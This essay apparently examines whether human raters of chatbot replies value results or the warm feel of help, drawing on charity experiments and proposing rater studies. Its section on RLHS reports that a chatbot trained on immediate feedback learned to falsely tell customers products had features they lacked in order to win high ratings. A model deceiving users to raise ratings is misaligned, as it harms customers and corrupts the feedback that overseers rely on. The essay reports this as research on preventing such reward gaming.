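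The evidence that crowd-out fell is weaker. In an analysis that combined both levels, the estimated fall was 18 percentage points (p = 0.07). The paper calls this statistically significant, but the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the estimate comes from one experiment with 85 people.

A related comparison gives firmer support. When the foundation gave more and the students still had $40, the students cut their gifts by 64 cents per extra dollar at the low level of help and by about 42 cents at the high level (p = 0.013 for the difference). Pure altruists would cut their gifts equally at both levels unless the effect of their own income on giving had changed, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues found no sign that it had. People who felt only warm glow would not have cut their gifts at all.

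They then estimated the weights that best fit all six decisions for a single typical donor. The altruism weight was 0.594 and the warm-glow weight was 0.021. The warm-glow weight was significantly different from zero (p = 0.022) but made up only 3.4 percent of the combined weight on giving. With these weights, the gift formula predicts crowd-out of 98 percent at the low level and 90 percent at the high level, a smaller fall than in the direct comparison.

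Students differed more than the result for the typical donor suggests. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues could estimate separate weights for 78 of the students, and classified 37 as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and 8 as motivated only by warm glow. The median share of warm glow in a student's combined weight was 2.6 percent, but the mean was 21 percent because a minority cared about it a great deal. Each student's weights rest on only six decisions, so some students are probably in the wrong group.

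### Why warm glow looks weaker here

People in Minnesota gave away about 20 percent of their money when it could not help the charity, which is puzzling if warm glow was so weak in Pittsburgh. The model explains only part of this giving. Chan and colleagues show that when the outcome is fixed, the best gift is β/(1 − α) of the donor's money. With the Pittsburgh weights, that is 0.021/0.406, or about 5 percent.

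Confusion about the rules and kindness to the experimenters may explain part of the remaining gap, since both could have raised gifts in the fixed-outcome tests. In Pittsburgh, the foundation's donation did not depend on what the student gave, so the student's gift did not save anyone else money.

The causes also differed. A child who has just lost her belongings, and who will get no books from anyone else, may arouse more concern than a large charity. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues expect their estimates to apply better to other humanitarian causes than to causes such as a person's old university.

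Averages also hide the few people with strong warm glow. Two of the Pittsburgh students had a weight of 0.5 on their own gift and none on the child's total, so the model predicts they would give away half their money in a fixed-outcome test. If one person in ten were like them, this group would add 5 percentage points to the average gift.

The Pittsburgh estimate could also be too low. Students who saw the foundation's donation change from one decision to the next may have guessed that they were supposed to respond to it, and this demand effect would make them look more altruistic. An experimenter could check for this by giving some people only one decision each.

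Chan and colleagues used the same utility function but a different method, calculating weights from the two decisions in their online test. Among people whose weights they could calculate, 27 percent put no weight on altruism and 12 percent put none on warm glow. In Pittsburgh the figures were about 10 and 47 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the amounts, charities and procedures all differed, but it suggests that the balance between the motives depends heavily on the method. Researchers should check weights from one kind of test before using them to predict giving in another.

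### Raters who can buy more help

To run the Pittsburgh experiment with raters, an experimenter needs a kind of help that raters can buy more of at a constant price. Suppose an applicant whose housing benefit has stopped sends a chatbot a long list of questions about the review, her arrears and her landlord's letters, and the chatbot answers only a few of them. A welfare adviser can improve the answer for 50 cents a minute, and a foundation has already paid for some of the adviser's time. The rater receives a cash bonus, decides how much of it to spend on extra minutes for this one applicant, and keeps the rest.

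The adviser answers the questions in random order, so that a later minute is on average as useful as an earlier one. Otherwise the adviser would answer the urgent questions first, and more outside help would make the rater's own money less effective. The experimenter also has to choose applicants with enough questions to fill 37 minutes, the most that the foundation and the rater could pay for together.

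The table shows what three imaginary raters would spend, with the Pittsburgh amounts divided by four. The pure altruist has a weight of 0.6 on altruism, the impure altruist has 0.4 on altruism and 0.1 on warm glow, and the last rater has 0.4 on warm glow only.

| Help already paid for | Rater's bonus | Pure altruist spends | Impure altruist spends | Warm glow only spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $11.50 | $6.50 | $5.36 | $4.60 |
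| $2.50 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $4.11 | $4.00 |
| $7.00 | $11.50 | $4.10 | $3.72 | $4.60 |
| $8.50 | $10.00 | $2.60 | $2.87 | $4.00 |
| $1.00 | $10.00 | $5.60 | $4.62 | $4.00 |
| $7.00 | $10.00 | $3.20 | $3.08 | $4.00 |

The first two rows measure crowd-out at a low level of outside help, and the next two measure it at a high level. The pure altruist takes back the whole $1.50 at both levels. The impure altruist takes back 84 percent at the low level and 57 percent at the high level, like the donor she is modelled on. The rater who feels only warm glow takes back 40 percent at both levels because she has less to spend. The last two rows show how much raters spend when their bonus is smaller but the applicant's outside help is the same, which separates the effect of the bonus from the effect of the help.

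Each rater makes all six decisions, and the experimenter draws one and carries it out. The bonus goes either to the rater or to the adviser, so the experimenter saves no money when a rater is generous. The instructions should state only the amounts, without calling the difference a tax, because that word alone changed the results in Eckel and colleagues' experiment.

Raters may also draw conclusions from the amount of outside help. Bolton and Katok suggest that a large government grant could make a cause look more deserving, or make donors feel a stronger duty to support it. If a rater thinks the foundation paid for 17 minutes because the case is desperate, she may spend more than she otherwise would, and her concern for the applicant will look like warm glow. The experimenter can prevent this by drawing the foundation's contribution at random and telling raters so.

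Some raters will spend everything or nothing in every decision, which makes their weights impossible to estimate. Chan and colleagues had this problem with 52 percent of their participants, who had only £1 to give. It affected women more than men, because 59 percent of women gave away the full amount, compared with 38 percent of men. Leaving these people out therefore changed the make-up of the sample. Larger bonuses would probably help, since the Pittsburgh students had at least $40 and only seven of the 85 had weights that were impossible to estimate.

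Raters could spend time instead of money. A rater with 40 minutes left in a paid session might choose between leaving early on full pay and staying to check and extend the answer herself. This is closer to real annotation, where care mostly takes time. But fast raters give more help per minute, so the time needed to give the same help varies from person to person. Some raters also enjoy the work, and an experimenter could mistake that enjoyment for warm glow. Money is better for estimating the weights, and a separate group could then spend time instead, to test whether the pattern holds.

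In another version, the applicant would already be due some time on the phone with a sympathetic volunteer, and the rater could pay for more. This would help to separate a taste for kindness from warm glow.

### From spending to labels

The spending decisions measure a rater's motives for helping someone at her own expense, not how she labels replies. A rater who feels no warm glow may still choose the comforting reply because she wrongly believes it works better. Another may love the feeling of helping and still label accurately, since doing so takes no money from her and may give her the same feeling. A developer should not treat how a rater spent her bonus as a reason to discard her labels or trust them more.

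To test whether motives predict labels, an experimenter must measure both in the same people. Each rater would make the six spending decisions in one session. In another, she would judge pairs of replies to different applicants. She would be told the results for the applicants, and other people would score the warmth of each reply. In some pairs, the warmer reply would have the worse result. From her choices, the experimenter could estimate how much of the outcome she gives up for a warmer reply, which is the ratio of her feel weight to her outcome weight, b/a. If motives predict labels, b/a should be higher among raters with a larger share of warm glow, β/(α + β).

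Half the raters should do the labelling first, because someone who has just spent $5 on an applicant may try to label in a way that fits her generosity. The experimenter should also check whether the total weight on giving, α + β, predicts b/a just as well. If it does, the result shows that generous people like warm replies, whatever the reason for their generosity.

The closest precedent is a study of efficiency in giving, *Cost-(in)effective public good provision* (Chan, Knowles and colleagues, 2021), in which 201 people from the recruitment site Prolific contributed to four group funds. Each person could put up to ten points into each fund, and a point in the best fund returned almost twice as much to the group as a point in the worst. Someone who wanted to help the group should have filled the best fund before putting anything into the next.

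The researchers scored each person's waste from 0, for contributing in the most efficient way, to 1, for filling the worst funds first. A person who spread 20 points evenly over the four funds would score 0.5. Everyone also made the same kind of paired charity decisions as in the online test, and the researchers used these decisions to sort them into four giver types.

| Giver type | Gave when the outcome was fixed | Gave when the gift added to the total | Share of participants | Average waste |
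|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-donor | No | No | 6% | 0.20 |
| Warm-glow giver | Yes | No | 15% | 0.33 |
| Pure altruist | No | Yes | 8% | 0.29 |
| Impure altruist | Yes | Yes | 70% | 0.34 |

Giver type did not predict how much people contributed to the funds, but warm-glow givers and impure altruists wasted significantly more than non-donors. This is some evidence that motives measured in one task can predict the quality of choices in another.

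The result is less helpful on the point that matters most for raters. Pure altruists wasted nearly as much as warm-glow givers, and the difference was not significant. In theory, pure altruists should waste nothing, since they care only about the total. All the significant differences involve the non-donors, and there were only about a dozen of them. Perhaps people who give to charity also like to support several causes, or non-donors think harder about returns.

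The mix of giver types also depends on where an experimenter recruits. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,062 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which 33 percent were non-donors and 39 percent impure altruists. An experimenter studying a company's annotators should therefore test those annotators.

### Asking instead of paying

The spending test is expensive. With the amounts in the table, the foundation's contribution and the rater's bonus together average $15 per rater, so 100 raters would cost $1,500 before wages. A questionnaire takes each rater a minute or two.

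In *A behaviorally validated warm glow questionnaire*, Carpenter, Lyford and Zhang (2024) gave 310 people in the United States a $2 bonus each, which participants could share with a charity under two sets of rules. Participants gave an average of 72 cents when their gifts added to what the charity received, and 55 cents when the charity would receive exactly $2 whatever they did. The researchers then looked for the survey questions whose answers best predicted each gift.

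Three questions predicted the fixed-outcome gift about as well as the whole survey did. In the first, people imagine an unexpected $1,000 bonus at work. Their company already plans to give $1,000 to charity but will reduce its gift by whatever they give. The second replaces the bonus with a lottery win and the company with a friend. The third describes the fixed-outcome experiment itself, with an imaginary $100. Together, the answers explained about 55 percent of the variation in gifts and, 83 percent of the time, correctly predicted whether a person gave anything.

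Even one answer was informative. People who said they would give at least $99 of the lottery money went to 81 cents on average in the real decision, compared with 30 cents for everyone else.

Questions about feelings did much worse. Saying that donating makes one happy was almost uncorrelated with the fixed-outcome gift (0.05), as was expecting to feel guilty about not donating. Asking raters whether they enjoy helping people would therefore probably reveal little about their warm glow. Asking about past gifts is also unreliable. When Chan and colleagues asked people what had mattered most the last time they gave, those who chose the total given by everyone did not have significantly higher altruism scores than those who chose their own contribution.

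The three-question version has its own weaknesses. Carpenter and colleagues checked it against a fixed-outcome decision, so it may also pick up kindness to the experimenter or confusion about the rules. The best predictor was a hypothetical copy of a decision that participants had made minutes earlier, and some may have repeated their answer just to be consistent. The researchers put other questions in between to reduce this problem, but a better test would have a new group answer the questionnaire days before making the real decision.

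An experimenter could give the questionnaire to 1,000 annotators and the spending test to a random 100 of them. If the two measures agree among the 100, the questionnaire can replace the spending test for the other 900. Even if they disagree, the questionnaire may still predict b/a, and adding it to the labelling study to find out would cost almost nothing.

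## Varying what raters know about the result

Crowd-out tests only work if raters have money or time to give up. An experimenter can instead change what raters know. For example, the experimenter could tell a rater that applicants did better after the plain reply than after the comforting one. If she cares about the applicants, she should become more likely to choose the plain reply, but if she only likes warmth, the news should make no difference.

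In practice the two kinds of rater are harder to tell apart. A rater who cares about results may not react to being told them if she had already guessed them or doesn't believe the figures, while one who doesn't care may react because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. Economists ran into several such problems when they gave donors information about charities.

### Evidence in a fundraising letter

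For *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2014), Karlan and Wood worked with Freedom from Hunger, a US charity that advises lenders to poor people in developing countries. In 2007 and 2008 the charity sent 34,673 letters to past donors. Every letter included the story of one woman, such as Sebastiana, a widow in the high Andes who had borrowed $64 to expand her small business. The ordinary version of her story ended with her hoping to buy a little land and her son running up to hug her. The other version replaced that ending with a paragraph saying that rigorous studies in Peru had found higher profits among women who received business training along with their loans.

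The new paragraph about research made no detectable difference on average. About 17 percent of people gave, and the paragraph's estimated effect on that share was 0.04 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. But each doubling of a donor's last gift raised the paragraph's effect on the chance of giving by about 1.5 points, so that large donors became more likely to give and small donors less likely. When Karlan and Wood divided donors into four groups by past gift, no single group's change was statistically significant, so the evidence that large and small donors reacted differently is stronger than the evidence that the paragraph changed giving among either.

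Their explanation uses a utility function with two motives:

U = c + βA(γg) + (1 − β)eW(g)

The donor keeps c and gives g. She believes that each dollar does γ units of good, and e is the strength of her emotional connection to the charity. The functions A and W stand for altruism and warm glow, and β is the weight she puts on altruism. Reading about research may raise γ, which affects only the altruistic part of her utility, and may also lower e, which affects only the warm glow. Karlan and Wood argue that altruists tend to make large gifts to a few charities, while people who give for the warm glow tend to make small gifts to many. In their data, 2.8 percent of donors had last given exactly $1.

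Even an altruist won't necessarily give more after learning that donations achieve more than she thought. If $50 does what she expected $100 to do, she may give $50 and spend the other $50 on herself. A rater choosing between two replies doesn't face this trade-off, because she gives up nothing extra by picking the better one.

Other explanations fit the mailing's results too. Large donors may be better educated and more comfortable with research, and Karlan and Wood could control only for average income and education where each donor lived. Large donors may also read their mail more carefully, though that wouldn't explain why small donors gave less. Small donors may have been distracted. The research paragraph replaced the hug, so the hug's absence, rather than the evidence, may have reduced their giving. In an earlier experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave less to feed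 a malnourished child when they also read statistics about famine in Africa.

An experimenter who shows raters the results should leave every warm sentence in the response. Raters who don't see the results should read something as dry as the results, so that both groups are equally distracted.

### Donors who spread their gifts

Donors may fail to act on information even when it is a simple number. In *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, Null studied 205 members of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California. Each member divided $100 of research money between their own club and three development charities with similar missions: CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America. They then divided the charities' share among the three under different matching rates. At each session, one randomly drawn decision by one person determined real payments.

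When all three charities had the same matching rate, 70 percent of people gave to all of them. Null then changed the rates, so that a dollar earned one charity an extra $1.50, another $1 and the third 50 cents. Someone who had been indifferent between the charities and cared only about the total they received should have moved the whole gift to the charity with the highest rate. Only 14 of the 205 did.

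Most people who reacted to the matching rates moved only part of their money. Suppose a donor has $60 and gives $30 to the charity with the highest matching rate, $20 to the next and $10 to the last. Her gifts attract $45, $20 and $5 in matching funds, or $70 in total. Giving everything to the first charity would have attracted $90, so she has forfeited $20 in matching funds, a third of her gift. Among people who changed their gifts, the forfeited funds came to almost 25 percent of what they gave.

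Warm glow could explain this if donors enjoy each separate gift and the pleasure of giving to any one charity declines as they give more. But a donor who isn't sure which charity does the most good may spread her money to reduce risk, as an investor does. To separate the two explanations, Null added a 20 percent risk that a charity's matching funds would not arrive, and let people buy a guarantee by accepting a lower match rate. Risk-averse donors should have bought the guarantee or spread their gifts more evenly. Of the 89 people who had changed their gifts but not moved everything, she classified 29 as risk-averse and attributed the behaviour of the other 60 to warm glow.

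That second figure depends on ruling out every other explanation. More than 80 percent of the people who supported several charities divided their money equally among them, perhaps as a rule of thumb. Some may have thought it unfair to drop a charity because a researcher had changed a number.

Null also tested whether people would pay for information. One charity would get $3 for each dollar donated and the other two $1.50, and donors could spend $5 of their gift to find out which charity had the higher rate. A donor who splits $60 evenly without knowing raises $120. If she spends the $5 and gives the remaining $55 to the charity with the higher rate, she raises $165. Of the 140 people who stood to raise more for the charities by paying, only 58 paid.

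Many people evidently had trouble with the calculation, so we can't conclude that the other 82 didn't care. When most of the participants faced the same choice with an investment for their own profit, 40 percent of those who would have gained from the information still didn't buy it. Better evidence of indifference comes from 24 people who paid for the information when the profit was theirs but not when it was the charities'.

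Someone may also avoid information because she does care. In experiments that Zachary Grossman reports, many people waited until after they had made a choice to look up how it affected someone else, and some paid to stay ignorant. His explanation is that ignorance lets people act selfishly and still think well of themselves. A rater who ignores a button marked "show what happened" may be afraid of what she will learn. The experimenter should therefore decide at random who sees the results, and offer the button only to a separate group to find out how many raters want to know.

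### Two certificates

People's choices can also change when an experimenter only draws their attention to facts they already have. Lilley and Slonim (2013), in *The Price of Warm Glow*, had 100 students in Sydney stuff envelopes for 40 minutes. The students could divide the time between volunteering for a charity that runs primary schooling in Uganda and doing paid work for an optometry firm. They also had $15 or $25, and could give the charity up to $15. In most of their 24 decisions, it was cheaper to help the charity by working for the firm and giving money than by volunteering.

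Suppose a student has $15 and fills one envelope a minute. The firm would pay her 30 cents for each one. The charity saves 30 cents for each envelope she fills as a volunteer, and it gets an extra 50 cents for every dollar she gives. If she gives $5 and volunteers for 30 minutes, the charity gains $7.50 from the gift and $9 from the work, or $16.50 in total. She gives up $5 in cash and $9 in wages, or $14. If she had worked only for the firm and given $11, the charity would have gained the same $16.50. The other $3, about 21% of what she gave up, did not benefit the charity. Lilley and Slonim treat this share as the least she must have paid for warm glow.

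Each student's screen also showed a certificate that they would take home. Half the students' certificates stated the money and minutes they had given, and the rest stated the total value to the charity. Both groups could see what every choice would earn for themselves and for the charity, so the certificates changed only the emphasis. Students whose certificate stated their own sacrifice wasted an average of 21 cents per dollar, compared with 16 cents for those whose certificate stated the charity's gain. With controls for students' characteristics, the difference was a statistically significant 5.5 cents.

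People can waste money for reasons other than warm glow. Economics and business students wasted less than others, and Lilley and Slonim acknowledge that those students may have been more attentive. The certificate about results also didn't make people more generous. The charity gained an average of $15.53 per student in that group and $17.36 in the other.

The size and position of a result on the screen may therefore matter to raters, as well as its content. An experimenter should keep the layout the same for everyone and test a more prominent display separately. Lilley and Slonim also asked students how they would feel if a charity they had supported turned out to have mostly failed. The highest answer on the seven-point scale was that they would be just as glad to have given, and each point toward it was associated with almost 3 cents more waste per dollar. It may be useful to ask raters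 a similar question about a response that turned out not to help.

### What the recipient knows about the giver

An experimenter can test whether a rater cares about the applicant by telling the rater how the applicant fared, and can test whether the rater wants to be seen as kind by telling the applicant what the rater chose. An experimenter who changes both at once can't tell which motive is at work.

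Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, changed only what the recipient knew. Students at Royal Holloway decided how much of £10 to give to a stranger chosen at random from UK phone directories. They put their coins in a sealed envelope, padded so that nobody, including the experimenters, could tell who had given what. The stranger received any coins by post. For half the students, the envelope also contained the experiment's instructions, from which the recipient could work out how generous the giver had been, while for the rest it contained no explanation.

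The explanation made almost no difference. Students gave 10.3 percent of the money when recipients would understand where it came from, and 9.4 percent when they wouldn't. In the first group, 15 of 36 students gave something, compared with 13 of 36 in the second. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, found that people's choices depended heavily on what the recipient would know. After 40 students had decided how to divide $10 with a stranger in the same room, the experimenters offered them $9 to leave quietly. The stranger would then get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share. Selfish students would have done better to keep the $10, and generous ones could have kept $9 and given away $1, but 11 of the 40 took the offer. In a second study, some recipients were never going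 to learn where any money came from, and only one of the students paired with them gave up money to leave. Dana and colleagues conclude that people often give because they don't want to disappoint someone's expectations.

The difference may come from whether the experimenters could see each student's choice. Koch and Normann hid the choices from everyone, while Dana and colleagues did not hide them from the experimenters. Hiding choices had already reduced giving in earlier experiments. In the published version of their paper, Koch and Normann (2008) combine their results with earlier ones and estimate that about half of the giving in such games comes from internal motives and the other half from external factors, such as being observed by the experimenter or the recipient.

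Researchers could tell half the raters that the applicant will learn which of two responses they chose for her, and the other half that she never will. All the raters would know that both responses work equally well. Suppose 58 percent choose the warm response in private and 66 percent when the applicant will find out. Being seen would then have roughly doubled the warm response's lead, from 0.32 to 0.66 in log-odds. However, the applicant might take comfort from knowing that a stranger chose kind words for her, which would give a rater who cares about her another reason to choose them.

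Annotators also know that their employer can see their ratings. To find out whether this affects how they rate, the experimenter could collect some ratings anonymously.

### Training a model on hindsight

The closest existing work on AI feedback is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what happens after a conversation and shows the rater the result before they judge. Otherwise, someone who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict what will come of it, and the AI can influence that prediction. If a model gets high ratings for raising people's hopes, it will learn to do so.

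Most of their experiments take place in an imaginary online shop. A customer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot can see eight features of each product, but the customer has to ask about them. Her true utility is −1 if she buys a product without the required feature and 0 if she buys nothing. If the product has the feature, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 gives her a utility of 0.77.

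In training, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, was used in place of human raters. It played a customer, made a purchase and chose which of two shops' chatbots had served it better. In the immediate-feedback setting it chose right after the purchase, and in the hindsight setting it chose after being told whether the product had the required feature. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 such comparisons per setting to train two smaller models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives results for the older one, Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

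| Feedback used in training | Customer's satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The chatbot learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. Hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction somewhat but left customers better off, even when the weaker model ran the simulation. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The training also affected behaviour beyond these tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, training with immediate feedback lowered the average score of the newer model, Llama-3-8B, from 0.44 to 0.43, while training with hindsight feedback raised it to 0.50.

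Liang and colleagues then tested versions of the newer model on 200 people. Each person shopped with one of the two chatbots, decided what to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
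|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although one chatbot left people much worse off. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. Once these users knew the results, their ratings fell by more than a point, so results did matter to them. They had been satisfied at first because they believed what the chatbot said, so the drop is not evidence that they had been rewarding a pleasant manner.

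The study can't measure how much weight raters give to the feel of helpfulness, because it never varied warmth while holding the result fixed. Participants were also judging help given to them with an imaginary purchase, and everyone received the same pay. Each person gave both ratings, so some may have lowered the second because they took being asked again as a sign that they should change it.

### Why hindsight helps

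The theory behind the method distinguishes two ways of valuing a conversation. Foresight value is the benefit a person expects, given what she believes when the conversation ends. Since the AI helped to form those beliefs, it can raise foresight value without doing her any good. Hindsight value is the benefit measured in a simulated state of the world that doesn't depend on what the AI said. If a chatbot falsely persuades a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the simulation still uses the product's actual specifications.

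Liang and colleagues also work out how much of the future a rater needs to see. Suppose benefits arrive over many steps, each counts γ times as much as the one before, and the best and worst possible benefits at any step differ by R. If raters see the first N steps, their comparison of two outcomes can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the limit on the error is 9 when raters see no further steps, 3.1 when they see 10 and 0.4 when they see 30. These limits apply only when raters see what really happened, and the formula doesn't limit the damage from an inaccurate simulator.

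Another reason for caution about the method is that Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against real ones in only ten scenarios. Thirty people judged each scenario, and the model agreed with the majority in all ten, but a majority verdict doesn't show how many people disagreed.

Hindsight can also leave out part of the result. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She got the racks she wanted but had no way of learning that she had overpaid by $180. The simulated result covered only the product she bought, so training did little to reward openness about the others.

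The outcome would be harder to simulate for the woman whose housing benefit has stopped. In the shop, the simulator only has to look up a feature, but here it has to predict whether she will send the form, which depends partly on how the reply makes her feel. The simulator therefore needs some of the conversation, and if it reads the reply, a confident tone may skew its prediction as easily as it misleads a person.

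### A figure on the screen

Raters who see a result may also change what they think they are supposed to judge. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed a calculation beside each route in their driving game, participants' choices agreed with it more often, even though nobody had told them to use it.

Reward models trained on choices made with the display led to near-perfect driving more often than those trained on choices made without it, for almost every dataset size. Teaching people to use a method had less consistent results. Reward models trained on the choices of people who had learned to add up points did comparatively poorly, even though those people had followed the method closely.

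Showing raters a result can change how much weight they give it, which is a problem for an experimenter who wants to know what they already care about. A rater who sees "62 percent of applicants sent the form" may choose by that number because it is the only one on the screen.

### The experiment with raters

The test for raters varies three things in every combination: whether a response is warm or plain, whether its outcome is better or worse, and whether raters see the outcome. It can use real results and still protect applicants.

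1. The experimenter writes a pool of responses for people whose housing benefit has stopped. All give correct advice. Some are warm and some plain, and some of each kind include a draft letter.
2. Applicants who have agreed to take part each receive one response at random. The experimenter records what share of them send a complete request for a review within five days. A welfare adviser then helps everyone who hasn't.
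3. The experimenter pairs warm responses with plain ones. In some pairs the two had equal results. In others, the plain response or the warm one did better by ten percentage points, which counts as one unit of outcome. The difference in warmth is the same in every pair.
4. Half the raters, chosen at random, see each response's result. The others see, in the same place and in the same type, how many applicants received it.
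5. Every rater chooses the better response for a new applicant in the same position.

The table shows invented percentages of raters who choose the warm response.

| Pair | Result hidden | Result shown |
|---|---|---|
| Equal results | 70% | 58% |
| Plain response one unit better | 64% | 35% |
| Warm response one unit better | 75% | 78% |

When the two responses have equal results and raters don't see those results, the warm response leads by ln(70/30), or 0.85. When raters see them, its lead falls to ln(58/42), or 0.32. This smaller lead is the feel weight, b, for the whole difference in warmth between the two responses.

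When raters can see that the plain response did one unit better, only 35 percent choose the warm one, which gives it a lead of ln(35/65), or −0.62. The one-unit difference in outcome lowers the lead from 0.32 to −0.62, so the outcome weight, a, is 0.94. Dividing 0.32 by 0.94 gives 0.34. For these raters, the extra warmth is worth about a third of a unit, or 3.4 percentage points in the share of applicants who send a complete request.

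The same weights suggest that raters who couldn't see the results expected the warm response to do better. Hiding the equal results added 0.52 to the warm response's lead. If both groups of raters care equally about outcomes, the expected difference was 0.52/0.94, or a little over half a unit. That mistaken belief accounted for about three-fifths of the warm response's original lead. Correcting it would still leave the other two-fifths, some of which may reflect the comfort that raters expected the applicant to feel.

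Raters who can't see the results may still notice better advice. When the plain response was one unit better, the warm response's lead fell by 0.27 (from 0.85 to 0.58) among raters who couldn't see the results, and by 0.94 among those who could. Raters reading only the text therefore seem to have picked up about 29 percent of the real difference.

The last row checks the equation. With a at 0.94 and b at 0.32, a warm response that did one unit better should lead by 1.26, so 78 percent of raters should choose it. If 95 percent chose it, raters would not be adding warmth and outcome in the way the equation assumes.

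This design also helps identify raters who use warmth only to break ties, because they should almost never choose the warm response when they can see that the plain one did better. In the example, 35 percent of raters still choose the warm one. They may be giving up some of the outcome for warmth, or they may not have noticed or believed the figures. A wider gap between the two results would help show which. With the plain response two units ahead, the equation predicts that 17 percent will choose the warm one. If the share stays near 35 percent, many raters are probably ignoring the results.

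### Good advice and bad luck

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck decided the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example from their driving game, in which a car that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random. One driver makes the best decision available, while the other makes a worse one and ends up in a better position. Someone who judges by results will prefer the driver who made the worse decision.

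Raters could make the same mistake if they saw what happened to only one applicant for each reply. Suppose 60 percent of applicants succeed after the practical reply and 30 percent after the comforting one. If the experimenter draws one applicant at random from each group, there is a 12 percent chance (0.4 × 0.3) that only the applicant who got the comforting reply succeeds, and a 42 percent chance (0.6 × 0.7) that only the applicant who got the practical reply does. So when the results differ, the worse reply looks better in 12 of 54 cases, or about 22 percent.

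Averages are much less affected by luck than single results. With 20 applicants for each reply, the worse reply would come out ahead less than 2 percent of the time, so raters in the experiment see the share of applicants who sent a complete request rather than one person's result. For ordinary training data, where each conversation happens only once, the developer could instead tell raters what the AI knew at the time and ask whether the advice was sound. Users rating their own conversations will usually know only their own result, so their later ratings will always partly reflect luck.

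### Hints and wrong forecasts

The experimenter can also measure how much raters follow a number regardless of what it means. A third group could see a figure unrelated to quality, such as the share of applicants who read each response on a phone. If they choose the warm response less often when the plain one has the higher phone figure, they are probably treating the number as a hint about which to choose. Suppose a ten-point gap in phone use lowers the warm response's lead by 0.2. Then perhaps 0.2 of the 0.94 attributed to the outcome is also a demand effect, and the outcome weight is closer to 0.74. Warmth would then be worth 0.43 of a unit instead of 0.34. This correction is rough, because raters may take a stronger hint from a relevant number than from an irrelevant one.

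Using different raters for the hidden and shown versions also helps, because someone who rates a pair, learns the result and then rates it again can easily guess what the experiment is about. Comparing two ratings from the same person gives a more precise estimate, though, so the experimenter could also run the experiment that way and see whether the change is larger.

Wrong results are a more serious danger when a developer uses simulated results for training. Suppose two responses work equally well, but the simulator scores the plain one a unit better. Raters who believe the simulated result will choose the warm response 35 percent of the time instead of 58 percent, and the reward model will learn to score the warm response too low. A wrong result can do more damage the more raters care about results, and it would not affect a rater with an outcome weight of zero.

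Liang and colleagues point out that the AI has no incentive to distort a simulation that doesn't depend on its answers. That protects against deception but not ordinary error. If the simulator always underestimates how many frightened people put a letter aside unopened, its results will favour responses that ask a lot of them. A developer could look for such errors by following up a random sample of real applicants and comparing their results with the simulated ones, separately for warm and plain responses. An error of the same size for both would cancel out when raters compare them, but an error that affects only one kind would look like a real difference in quality.

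## Checking comprehension, consistency and sample size

In the invented results for the housing-benefit experiment, raters who saw the outcomes valued the extra warmth as much as a 3.4-percentage-point increase in the share of applicants who sent a complete request. The figure could be higher among raters who care no more about warmth than these do, because some may not take in the results, some may have no settled opinion about the two responses, and some may think "helpful" means "comforting". Collecting more ratings helps only with unsettled opinions, and only if the errors are random.

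### Raters who miss the figures

Suppose one rater in five overlooks the displayed results and chooses as if they were hidden. In pairs with equal results, the warm response's share rises from 58 to 60.4 percent. In pairs where the plain response did one unit better, it rises from 35 to 40.8 percent. The feel weight, b, rises from 0.32 to 0.42, and the outcome weight, a, falls from 0.94 to 0.79. Warmth now seems to be worth 5.3 percentage points, although the raters' values haven't changed.

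Random clicking does less harm. If one rater in five clicks at random, both weights shrink, to 0.26 and 0.75, but their ratio still makes warmth worth about 3.4 points. This holds only if the computer randomises which response appears on the left. Otherwise a careless rater who always clicks left will favour one kind of response. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of human judgments about advertising in chatbot replies, used random order and an attention check with a verifiable answer.

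A short quiz can identify raters who have misunderstood. It could show a practice pair and ask what the number beside each response counts and which response has the higher number. In the spending test, it could ask how many minutes of an adviser's time $2 will buy. The quiz should cover only facts that matter to the choice, since most of the errors Tonin and Vlassopoulos recorded were about the experimenters' contribution, not the charity's total.

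All raters should take the same comprehension quiz before the experimenter assigns them to groups. If only the raters who see results take it, and the experimenter drops those who fail, that group will be more attentive than the other, making the comparison unfair. Raters who fail can reread the instructions and try again, and the experimenter can then report the results with and without those who fail twice.

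### The same pair on another day

Raters who understand the task may still change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them rejudged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. This rose to 74 percent for pairs where they had first called one response much better, and fell to 59 percent where they had called it slightly better.

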